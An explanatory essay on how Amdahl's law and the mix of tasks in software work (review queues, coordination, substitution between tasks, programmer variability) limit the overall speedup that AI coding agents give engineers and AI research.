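# How the mix of tasks in software work limits the speedup from AI engineers

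## The question and the basic arithmetic

Software engineering is the work of designing, building, testing and maintaining computer programs. Writing code is the most visible part of the job and the part AI has taken over fastest. Much of it is now done by coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps from one instruction. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

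Besides writing code, engineers decide what to build, hunt for faults, read each other's changes, sit in meetings and wait for machines. An AI that speeds up only the coding doesn't shorten these other tasks, so the question is how much faster the whole job gets. A simple first answer goes back to a 1967 argument about computer hardware, and most of the later disagreement is about what that answer leaves out.

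### One change, from request to release

Suppose the customers of an online shop want to save a basket and come back to it the next day. An engineer first designs the feature, deciding how long the shop keeps a basket, what happens if a price changes overnight, and which database holds the data. Much of this design work consists of asking other people. The engineer then writes the code, tests it, finds that it loses baskets when a customer logs in on a second device, and debugs it.

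Next the engineer opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for others to check and merge into the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections and eventually approves them. A build and test pipeline compiles the changed code and runs its tests automatically, often several times during the process. The last step is deployment, the release of the new version to users, which careful companies do gradually so that they can reverse it. Coordination here means the meetings, planning and messages that accompany all these steps.

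A blog essay, *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, makes much the same argument and describes the delays that matter more once coding is fast. A test pipeline that takes over 30 minutes is a nuisance when a change takes two days to write, but it is most of the wait when the change takes twenty minutes. Agents also write bugs quickly, so a change may need more rounds of coding and testing before it does what the customer wanted.

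The speed of software work can be measured by elapsed time or by throughput. Elapsed time is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish, including waits. Throughput is the amount of work finished per week. If a pull request sits for a day before anyone reads it, its elapsed time grows by a day, but the author's throughput may hardly fall, because the author starts on something else. A claim that AI makes software development "twice as fast" could refer to either measure.

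### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s many computer designers expected the next large gains to come from running many processors in parallel on one problem. Amdahl (1967), writing at IBM, argued that the gains would be smaller than expected. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went to "data management housekeeping", which had to happen in sequence, so extra processors could not share it. A special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would cap throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate, and that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

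The 1967 paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears Amdahl's name is easy to derive. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. Speed up a share p of it by a factor s and leave the rest alone. The fast part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole job runs faster by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In software work, p is the accelerated share, the fraction of total working time that AI speeds up, and s is the task speedup, how many times faster that kind of task goes. As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). This is the ceiling. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, the ceiling is 2, even for an AI that codes instantly and for free. (At 40% housekeeping the formula gives a ceiling of only 2.5, so Amdahl's five to seven seems to presuppose the leaner, special-purpose machine.)

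The same reasoning gives the overall speedup when parts of a job speed up by different amounts. It is 1/(w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …), where each w is one part's share of the original time and each s is that part's speedup. Nematallah (2026) derives this formula in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*.

### An example week

The table below shows a hypothetical 40-hour week, 12 hours of which are coding, and how long the same work would take under three assumptions about AI.

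| Hours spent on | Before AI | Coding 10× faster | Coding 10× faster, review time doubles | Coding 10× and testing 3× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Testing and debugging | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Coordination | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Review | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Design | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Builds and waiting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 29.2 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Overall speedup | 1 | 1.37 | 1.17 | 1.68 |

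Suppose an engineer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 28 hours on other work. Doubling the coding speed makes the week's work 1.18 times as fast overall, and coding ten times as fast makes it 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the overall speedup would be 40/28, or 1.43, so a tenfold increase in coding speed already achieves most of the possible gain.

The column in which review time doubles assumes that each feature takes twice as long to review, because it brings more code to read or code that is harder to check. A rise in total review load does not by itself reduce the speedup. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company whose managers ordered staff to double throughput with AI, and whose review load rose to match. Twice the finished work with twice the reviewing is the same amount of review per feature,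 which the formula already includes. There is some evidence that AI increases the amount of code per feature. In an early-2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, as Kwa (2026) reports. Only ten developers supplied the data for that range, but a doubling lies well inside it. In the example, review would have to grow from 5 hours to 15.8, a little over three times, before it cancelled the whole gain from faster coding.

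Even without any doubling, review now takes about four times as long as coding in the example week. An engineer in the interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manual review takes three to four times as long as the AI takes to write the code, so the invented figures are not far-fetched.

In the last column, AI also makes testing and debugging three times faster, while review stays at five hours, and the overall speedup is 1.68. Here, a modest gain on this second task helps more than any further gain on coding. Even if coding and testing were both instantaneous, the overall speedup could not exceed 2.

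The accelerated share has to come from the week before AI. Afterwards, coding fills only 1.2 of 29.2 hours, about 4%, and putting 4% into the formula would make AI coding look almost worthless. Treating the old split as the new one is an equally easy mistake, and it overstates the gain. In a February analysis of its staff's work with a coding agent, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with the agent, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. It puts the total speedup at 2.5. That is correct for the researcher's new day, which would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI. But if the researcher spent four hours on each before AI, the same work now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours and the speedup is 1.6.

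METR (2026) argues in a second note, from May, that the true gain in value lies between the two figures, provided that people divide their time sensibly. The figure for the old day is too low because it ignores the benefit of shifting effort towards tasks that now take less time. The figure for the new day is too high because it counts every task at the time it would have taken before AI, including tasks that nobody would have thought worth that much time, which METR's staff call "Cadillac tasks".

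### Four speedups that share a name

Much confusion about AI and productivity comes from quoting a number for one thing as if it described another. Four quantities need separate names.

Task speedup is s in the formula. In METR's February analysis, seven technical staff cut their time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on the work they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on productivity gains, partly because people give an agent the tasks where they expect it to help.

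One engineer's throughput should rise by less. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are self-estimates, and METR gives reasons to suspect that even the lower figures are too high.

A firm's output of finished software is yet another quantity, because engineers depend on each other. In the example week, the engineer spends five hours reviewing colleagues' code. The first engineer on a team to adopt an agent saves hours on coding, while everyone else reads the longer pull requests. Once the whole team has agents, each engineer saves hours on coding but also has longer pull requests to read. The benefit to the firm depends on pass-through, the part of a gain at one stage, such as more code, that shows up at a later stage, such as more releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*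 (2026) finds that AI-written code and human review are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

The pace of AI research depends on computing power as well as engineers' work. As Tadepalli (2026) describes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, but they need R&D compute, the computing power a company spends on experiments and development, to run the tests and find out which ideas work. So the research progress multiplier, the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress, is normally smaller than labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what the staff can do with computing power held fixed.

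Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates how much Anthropic's increase in code output speeds up its research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives a labour uplift of 2.83 in Kwa's simplest model. Applying a rough rule for the role of compute then gives a research progress multiplier of about 1.8. The labour uplift exceeds the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets for a half share because Kwa assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, which Amdahl's law does not allow. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution.

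METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to measure the pace of research directly. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR attributes most, but not all, of that acceleration to AI. A doubling of pace is compatible with an eightfold increase in the company's code output.

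### Why forecasters care

In many forecasts of very rapid AI progress, AI first automates coding at an AI company, which speeds up the company's research and brings better AI sooner, and that AI speeds up research further. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls AI that achieves the first step an "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as existing once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast dates depend a good deal on how much AI speeds up research before that point. When the group rebuilt its model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later than in its earlier model, in significant part because the forecasters expected a smaller speedup along the way.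 They have since moved their dates earlier again.

The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* brought the 1967 argument into this debate in April 2025. A related discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives a numerical example in which AI research consists of 200 activities. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little help with the last 10. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, progress can speed up by at most a factor of 100. That limit is high, but it drops to 20 if they make up 5% of the work and to 10 if they make up 10%. A forecast of extreme acceleration therefore depends on the small share of work that AI barely helps with, which nobody has measured well.

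An AI engineer's effect on research could be limited by its skill or by the mix of tasks. Skill is how well the AI does its work compared with ordinary engineers or with the best ones, and more skill raises s in the formula. The mix of tasks sets p. By this formula, past a certain point, more skill at coding adds little to the overall speedup. In the example week, an AI that codes a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speedup from 1.37 to 1.42, while one that does coding, testing and debugging ten times faster raises it to 1.82.

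Greater skill at one task can shrink the others. Code with fewer faults needs less debugging and is easier to review. Something similar is true of research, according to the discussion of the 200 activities. An AI that is excellent at choosing experiments can make up for some slowness in running them, since it needs fewer. A sufficiently capable AI also adds whole tasks to the share of work that is accelerated. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase, and Anthropic calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company still names human code review as a new bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law to explain it.

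## What theory says about the size of the limit

Amdahl was writing about computers. Brooks (1986) made the classic version of the argument for programmers two decades later. *No Silver Bullet* predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. In an earlier book, Brooks had argued that adding people to a project can slow it down because they have to communicate. Both arguments concern human programmers and the tools of the time, so it isn't obvious that they carry over to AI.

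### Brooks's nine-tenths argument

Brooks divides software work into essential and accidental tasks. The essential tasks are working out what data the program holds, how its parts relate, and what should happen in each case. The accidental tasks are expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run on a real machine. ("Accidental" here means incidental.) By Amdahl's law, removing the accidental tasks entirely gives a tenfold gain only if their share of the time, p, is at least nine tenths.

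Brooks thought p was much smaller. In a 1995 follow-up chapter, *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, he put it at about half or less, which caps the gain at a factor of 2. He called this an opinion that measurement could in principle settle, and noted that none of his critics had put the share as high as nine tenths. Earlier tools had more work to remove. Most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain, so by the same arithmetic, the work those languages removed must have filled at least 80% of programmers' time.

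*Against essential and accidental complexity*, an essay by the programmer Dan Luu, objects that nobody can know p, because people don't attempt projects that current tools make hopeless. Microsoft had 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers working on Windows 2000, but merging code was so difficult that the team made only about 100 changes on a good day. Luu estimates that a decade after Brooks wrote, better version control, better testing and faster machines still offered an easy tenfold gain. This is a good objection to any permanent ceiling, but a weaker one to a ceiling on a given list of work in a given year, which is all that Amdahl's law provides.

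The distinction between essence and accident is also a poor guide to what AI can do. Brooks expected little from the AI of the 1980s. He thought speech recognition, for instance, would only make programs easier to express, when the hard part was deciding what to express. But a coding agent does essential work when it proposes a database design or identifies that a saved basket needs an expiry date. Brooks's ceiling therefore applies to AI only as long as AI is limited to accidental work. For current agents, p has to include every task that AI speeds up, whether essential or accidental.

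### Communication between workers

Brooks's earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, deals with the number of workers. If each of n people has to coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for a team of three, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. New members also need training, which takes time from the people who already know the project. Some work, especially debugging, has to be done in sequence however many people are available.

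In Brooks's example, a job should take three people four months, but the first quarter takes two months instead of one. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, and the team has to divide the work again. At the end of that month, more than seven person-months of work remain, and the five people have one month left. The product is as late as if nobody had joined. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

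Some of these problems are milder for AI workers. Copies of one model start with the same skills, and a new copy can read the project's documents in minutes. The number of pairs that must communicate depends on how people organise the agents. Ten agents that report only to one engineer add ten pairs. AI might even reduce the number of human pairs, from 45 to 10 if five engineers with agents can do the work of ten.

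On the other hand, someone has to fit together everything the agents produce. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, adds this cost to Brooks's. In Liang's model, the elapsed time for n people is

T = cE/n + βn + γτn,

where E is the size of the task, c is the human effort needed per unit of it, β is the cost of coordinating people, τ is how many times more each person produces with agents, and γ is the cost of integrating that output. More people shorten the first term and lengthen the other two, so there is a best team size, √(cE/(β + γτ)). In Liang's example, agents that make each person ten times as productive shrink the best team from 100 people to 18 and cut the elapsed time from 100 units to 55.

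Most of the shrinkage in this example happens because less human work remains, although Liang concludes that AI makes large teams less efficient. Even with no integration cost, the best team would fall to 32. The project finishes only 1.8 times as fast, but it uses about a tenth as much staff time and leaves 82 people free for other projects, so the gain in throughput is close to tenfold. Liang assumed the values of β and γ rather than measuring them.

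*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measures how much faster teams of AI agents finish tasks than a single agent does, and compares that speedup with the limit under Amdahl's law. Adding agents brought almost no speedup on highly sequential tasks, and even on highly parallel tasks the teams stayed well below the limit. Sequential work evidently limits AI teams too, and the shortfall on parallel tasks suggests that coordination also slows them down.

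### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but engineers often have some choice. They can build three versions of the saved basket and let customers try them instead of holding a week of meetings about it. Brooks recommended prototypes because clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried something. When code takes less time to write, it makes sense to replace some meetings with code.

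The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far this can go. Suppose that each task took a share w of the time before AI, that AI speeds it up s times, and that people can move their time freely between tasks. If they choose the best mix, output rises by a factor of

[Σ w·s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)).

A task that AI speeds up s times takes 1/s as much time as before. The expression in the formula is one over the time needed to produce a unit of output, after people have shifted towards the tasks that now take less time as far as σ allows. At σ = 0 they can't shift at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law in Nematallah's version for many tasks. At σ = 1 it becomes the product of s^w over all tasks.

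The table applies the formula to a job in which coding takes 30% of the time and becomes ten times faster.

| σ | Overall speedup | Ceiling if coding took no time | Share of time still spent coding | Amount of code written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.37 | 1.43 | 4% | 1.4× |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 7% | 2.4× |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 12% | 4.0× |
| 1 | 2.00 | none | 30% | 10× |

At this speedup, it makes little difference whether σ is 0 or 0.5. The difference grows as coding gets faster, because the overall speedups approach ceilings that are further apart. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Kwa's labour uplift of 2.83 from eight times the code corresponds to σ = 1 with coding as half the work. Under Amdahl's law, an eightfold coding speedup with the same share would give 1.78.

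The last two columns suggest how to tell the cases apart in practice. If σ is near 0, engineers with much faster tools should almost stop coding. If it is near 1, they should code for as many hours as before and write much more code. The columns also show why the amount of code is a bad measure of output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates from GitHub data that σ is 0.25. At that value, engineers write 2.4 times as much code but finish 1.46 times as much work.

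Economists call the scarce task in such models the weak link. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* traces the idea to work by Kremer in 1993 and Jones in 2011, and cites later models by Aghion and colleagues and by Jones that apply it to AI. In these models, if the tasks AI takes over and the remaining tasks are complements, even completely automating the tasks AI takes over yields a finite gain.

Kremer's version, the O-ring theory, concerns quality. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the product. If a release takes ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, the whole release succeeds 60% of the time. Making one step perfect raises this only to 63%, but bringing all ten to 99% raises it to 90%. Gans and Goldfarb's 2026 model of automation gives more reason for hope, because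 a worker who hands some steps to a machine has more time for the others and can do them better.

### When people cannot move between stages

The formula above assumes that an hour saved on coding becomes an hour of design or review. In many companies it doesn't, at least not quickly. For example, if only two people are allowed to approve changes to the payment system, a junior developer who now codes in a tenth of the time can't take over their work.

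*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* models this case. Production runs in stages, from lines of code through files, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with the effort of people at that stage, and that effort stays fixed. The model has a parameter θ for how sensitive a stage is to what comes from upstream: a small rise of 1% in upstream output raises the stage's own output by θ%. If upstream output grows by a factor of A, the stage's output grows by

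[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1, even unlimited upstream output multiplies the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)). With θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, that limit is 1.26. Doubling upstream output already gives 1.21, so further increases add little.

If people could move freely between tasks, unlimited coding speed would give a speedup of 2.52, with the same σ and coding taking half the time. This is twice the fixed-staff limit of 1.26, because moving the idle half of the staff doubles the effort on the remaining work. At σ = 0, Amdahl's law allows a doubling but the fixed-staff limit is 1, or no gain, because the entire gain in Amdahl's law comes from people finishing one task sooner and starting the next.

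The loss accumulates over several stages. With the same θ and σ throughout, unlimited output at one stage raises output at the next by 26%, at the one after by 10%, and at the third by less than 5%. Most of the gain disappears at the first human stage. A tool that doubles output just before the last stage therefore raises final output by 21%, much more than one that makes code unlimited three stages earlier.

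Demirer, Musolff and Yang, the economists who built this model, call fixed effort a significant simplification, since developers do shift their time in response to AI. Real companies should fall between the two cases and get closer to free movement over the years as they retrain and hire.

### Queues and critical paths

None of these formulas includes waiting, and how long a change waits for review depends on how busy the reviewer is.

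Queueing theory gives the average wait. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the standard formula to people who handle requests escalated by the agents, and the same formula works for code review. If c reviewers can each complete μ reviews a day and λ requests arrive a day, the average wait is P/(cμ − λ), where P is the chance that all reviewers are busy when a request arrives. For a single reviewer, P is λ/μ. The table shows the wait for one reviewer who can handle ten pull requests in an eight-hour day, if requests arrive at random and review times vary a good deal.

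| Pull requests per day | Time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 48 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 9 | 90% | 7.2 hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 working days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 working days |

Going from 8 to 9.5 pull requests a day, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the wait almost five times as long. At 11 a day, the backlog grows by one pull request every day, so the wait has no stable average. A team with some slack in review can thus adopt a coding agent and notice no delay, while a team with slightly busier reviewers sees its delivery times rise sharply. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found such congestion at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests outpaced the reviewers, total delivery times rose, and the queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed.

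Waits also depend on how much job lengths vary. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that AI can shorten the average job and still lengthen the queue if a few of its plausible-looking errors take very long to sort out. Suppose that, for the earlier reviewer with 8 pull requests a day, AI cuts 95% of reviews to 24 minutes each, but the other 5% take 6.8 hours. The average review falls from 48 minutes to 43, but the average wait rises from 3.2 hours to 4.4 because each slow review holds up every pull request behind it.

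Throughput can rise even as the queue grows. The reviewer in the last row of the table finishes almost twice as many reviews as the reviewer in the first row. Long waits reduce throughput indirectly, for instance when a change has waited so long that it conflicts with newer code and its author has to rework it.

Even without congestion, faster coding may not shorten delivery time, because some steps run in parallel. The delivery date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose the saved basket takes five days to code and three to test, while lawyers spend fifteen days checking whether the shop may store the data. Release then takes one more day, so the feature arrives after sixteen days, and cutting coding to half a day doesn't change that. If the legal check took only six days, the same cut would reduce delivery time from nine days to seven. Coding would take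 four and a half days less but delivery only two days less, because the legal check would then take longer than coding and testing combined.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies similar reasoning to chip design, where checking is especially demanding. An agent can propose more circuit variants than engineers and their testing tools can examine, so the number of proposals can rise while the number of accepted changes falls. Even a one-line change can need extensive checking, because it can affect the timing of a large part of a chip. Wang proposes measuring the time until someone responsible accepts the change, rather than the time until the code exists.

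*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes a stricter claim, based on the management theorist Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, that speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck does not increase the output of the whole system. This is true of the fixed-staff model at σ = 0, but it is too strict for a team whose programmers can also review code, since those who finish writing early can help clear the review queue.

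### Ways around the slow step

The simplest remedy is to speed up more than one stage, as when AI also sped up testing in the example week. Review is an obvious candidate, but AI has not clearly made it easier so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that 82% of 2,590 survey respondents had used AI for review. Comparing respondents by how much they used it did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of a growing review load. This is a correlation, and people with too much to review may be the most eager to try an AI reviewer, which would hide some of the benefit.

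Teams can also drop a slow step, such as checking the AI's work partway through. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models work as a sequence of steps, in which AI can do several in a row before a single human check. Suppose a task has three steps, and an engineer takes ten minutes to instruct the AI and check the result on each attempt, whether the attempt covers one step or all three. Failed attempts are repeated from the start. If the AI succeeds at each step half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes on average. Checking only at the end takes 80, because all three steps succeed together just one time in eight. At 90% success per step, checking every step takes 33 minutes and checking only at the end takes 14.

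A better AI therefore saves time both because fewer attempts fail and because, past a certain point, the intermediate checks stop being worthwhile. The gain can come suddenly, when a firm reorganises the work. Firms can also merge jobs, so that one engineer with AI takes a feature from design to release without handing it over. In data on American occupations, Demirer and colleagues find that the tasks people give to AI tend to be next to each other in the workflow, as the model predicts. This evidence is weaker than it might appear, because a language model supplied the order of the tasks.

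Dropping a check is a gain only if quality holds up. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, AI-written pull requests were larger than others but merged at the same rate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cautions that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become lenient or automatic, and that later fixes and reversals of merged code are a better one.

Another way around the limit is to do less work. Brooks wrote a project's total time as a sum over tasks, multiplying each task's frequency by the time it takes. Faster tools reduce the time per task, and better decisions reduce the frequency. The most radical option in *No Silver Bullet* is to buy a program instead of building one. A team might also learn from prototypes that four of its ten planned features are useless. Building only six is a speedup of 1.67, and if faster coding speeds up the project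 by a further factor of 1.37, the total is 2.28. Amdahl's law doesn't limit the gain from cutting work, because it assumes a fixed set of tasks. That gain depends on judgement about what is worth building, and time spent on prototypes reduces it.

Finally, the project can grow. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) argues that people with faster computers take on bigger problems rather than solve the same ones sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and colleagues ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors. Sequential work took up 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's law gives speedups of about 110 to 200, but they reported 1,016 to 1,021. The speedups were higher because they had made the simulations larger as they added processors. The parallel work grew with the size of the problem, while program loading and other sequential steps did not.

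Gustafson's formula adds up the work done in the new, faster run. If engineers still spend 30% of their week coding, but code ten times as fast, they do 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 times as much work in a week as before. METR's figure of 2.5 for a researcher's new day comes from the same calculation. Shi (1996) argues in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical. In the example above, coding would have taken 81% of the time on the larger job without AI, and Amdahl's law with that share also gives 3.7.

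The disagreement is about whether the larger job is worth doing and whether its slow part stays the same size. A bigger simulation doesn't make the program take longer to load, but more code does take longer to review. Gustafson's reply therefore works best for software that needs little review, such as one-off analyses, prototypes and tools that engineers write for themselves. It also fits Luu's point that better tools make new projects possible, though the time those projects would have taken at the old speed may overstate their value, as with METR's "Cadillac tasks".

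### The novelty bottleneck

How far projects can grow depends on how much human effort each additional piece requires. Liang models a task as a series of E decisions. In a fraction ν of them, the "novel" ones, the agent can't predict what the person wants. An agent building the saved basket can guess that the basket should survive a login, but not whether the shop wants to honour last week's prices. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. Each of these takes effort in proportion to the size of the task, so the total is

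H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E,

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing the work. A better agent lowers these costs, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations 30% of decisions are novel, and human effort comes to 0.84 units per decision. With a more accurate agent that catches most of its own errors, it falls to 0.36. Of that, 0.30 goes on specifying the novel decisions, so improving the agent's accuracy further can save very little.

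Errors also add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. Someone has to check its work at regular intervals, and longer tasks need more checks.

Liang's comparison of ν to the sequential share in Amdahl's law is loose, because the sequential share is a property of the job, whereas ν depends on what the agent already knows and falls when the agent learns a company's habits. The speedup can also be large even if human effort grows in proportion to the task. If that effort falls to a tenth, people get ten times as much done at any task size, as Liang acknowledges. Liang describes the proportionality as "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows almost directly from the assumption that every decision takes effort of its own.

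The more contentious prediction is that human effort either grows in proportion to the task's size or stays small and fixed, with nothing in between. Liang calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong and lists ways it could fail. One high-level instruction might settle many smaller decisions. Automatic tests or mathematical proofs might replace human inspection, though knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal what the person wanted. Liang thinks the prediction is most likely to fail because agents learn during the task. If an agent asked fewer and fewer questions as it worked, human effort could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Writing in March 2026, Liang saw no system that did this.

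The model does allow a fixed effort when people can state a goal completely and a machine can check the result, as in much chip optimisation. Liang gives the example of telling an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year, which only seems to meet these conditions. The agent might propose something legally dubious, or an app that would collapse after six months, and its owner would then discover preferences the instruction left out.

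## Studies of how much programmers differ

Long before coding agents, many people in the industry believed that the best programmers were ten times as productive as ordinary ones. If that is true, companies already have some experience with people who code far faster than their colleagues but go through the same reviews, builds and meetings. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls the tenfold difference one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, thinks people have greatly exaggerated it. Much of the dispute is about whether to compare the best programmer with the worst or with an average one.

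### The 28-to-1 ratio

The original study, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), compared debugging online, at a terminal that responded at once, with debugging offline, where programmers handed in each run and got the result two hours later. The main experiment had twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience. Each wrote two programs, one that evaluated algebraic equations and one that found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells, and debugged one online and the other offline. A second experiment gave nine trainees simpler problems.

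Online debugging was faster, but Sackman and colleagues thought the differences between people might matter more in practice. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The ratios for time spent writing the two programs were 16 to 1 and 25 to 1.

In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey reexamined the raw data. The programmer who took 170 hours wrote in machine language and debugged offline, while the one who took 6 hours used a high-level language online. The famous ratio therefore mixes differences between people with differences between tools. After separating the two, Dickey found a range of only 5 to 1 among the programmers themselves. For the eight who already knew the high-level language, working online was 2.53 times as fast as working offline, mainly because offline work involved two-hour waits.

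Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, separated online from offline work and got a ratio of 14 to 1 between the slowest and fastest programmers. Also removing the machine-language programmers reduced it to 9.5 to 1. That gap is still large, but a ratio of slowest to fastest can grow almost without limit as more people take part, because somebody always takes a little longer.

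Prechelt collected the working times of 614 people on 61 tasks from many experiments, and compared only people who had done the same task under the same conditions. The typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half. The slowest quarter usually took 2 to 3 times as long as the fastest quarter, and rarely more than 4 times as long. People differed more when writing new programs than when maintaining or understanding existing ones. Most participants were computer science students, and Prechelt warns that working programmers may differ more because their training varies more.

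### The coding war games

Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister ran "coding war games" with more than 600 developers from 92 companies, according to a passage from Susan Cain's book *Quiet* in Farnam Street's *increasing the productivity of computer programmers and engineers* (2012). Each participant designed, coded and tested a program at their own desk during business hours. Each also had a partner from the same company, who worked separately, so DeMarco and Lister could compare developers within a company as well as across companies.

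The best participants in the war games outperformed the worst by 10 to 1. But Prechelt reports that in the 1984 games, with 166 developers from 35 organisations, the ratio between the slower and faster halves was only 1.9. The war games can support a claim of "ten times" or "two times", depending on which groups are compared.

Productivity also varied with the workplace. Programmers with a private workspace and a way to cut off interruptions were more than twice as productive as equally skilled programmers in worse conditions, according to *Benefits of individual offices*. Nobody assigned the offices at random, and a company that provides quiet rooms may also have better tools or attract better people. Still, DeMarco and Lister claimed that organisations differed almost as much as individuals, so some of the apparent difference in skill may come from the surroundings.

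### The same programmer on different tasks

A programmer who finishes one task very quickly may be slow on the next. To see how much this matters, Nichols used records from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers learn to measure and plan their own work. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had taught the course for years with the same ten exercises. Nichols selected the 494 participants who used C and completed all ten exercises. Most exercises took between two and six hours.

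On a single exercise, the slowest person could take 55 times as long as the fastest. Over the whole course, the slowest took about 17 times as long as the fastest, and half of the participants were within a factor of two of each other. Individual rankings varied widely, with the average participant's best and worst places 249 apart out of 494. Nichols concludes that about half of the variation in effort lies within individual programmers. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, reanalysed the same records with a different statistical model and put that share at 37%. By either estimate, a one-off test exaggerates the lasting differences between people.

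Nichols said in a Changelog interview, *The 10x developer myth*, that some participants were managers who had not programmed for a while, so the slowest results should be read with some caution. The course also had only loose controls on quality, so some fast finishers may have been less careful.

Jørgensen added three more sets of data, for 21 tasks in all. On average, a programmer at the 90th percentile was four times as productive as one at the 10th. A lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, fitted about half of the tasks best. If productivity follows that distribution, a programmer at the 90th percentile is twice as productive as the median one, and only about one programmer in 100,000 is ten times as productive as the median. A fitted curve is unreliable that far out, but it suggests that tenfold gaps over the median are very rare on tasks like these.

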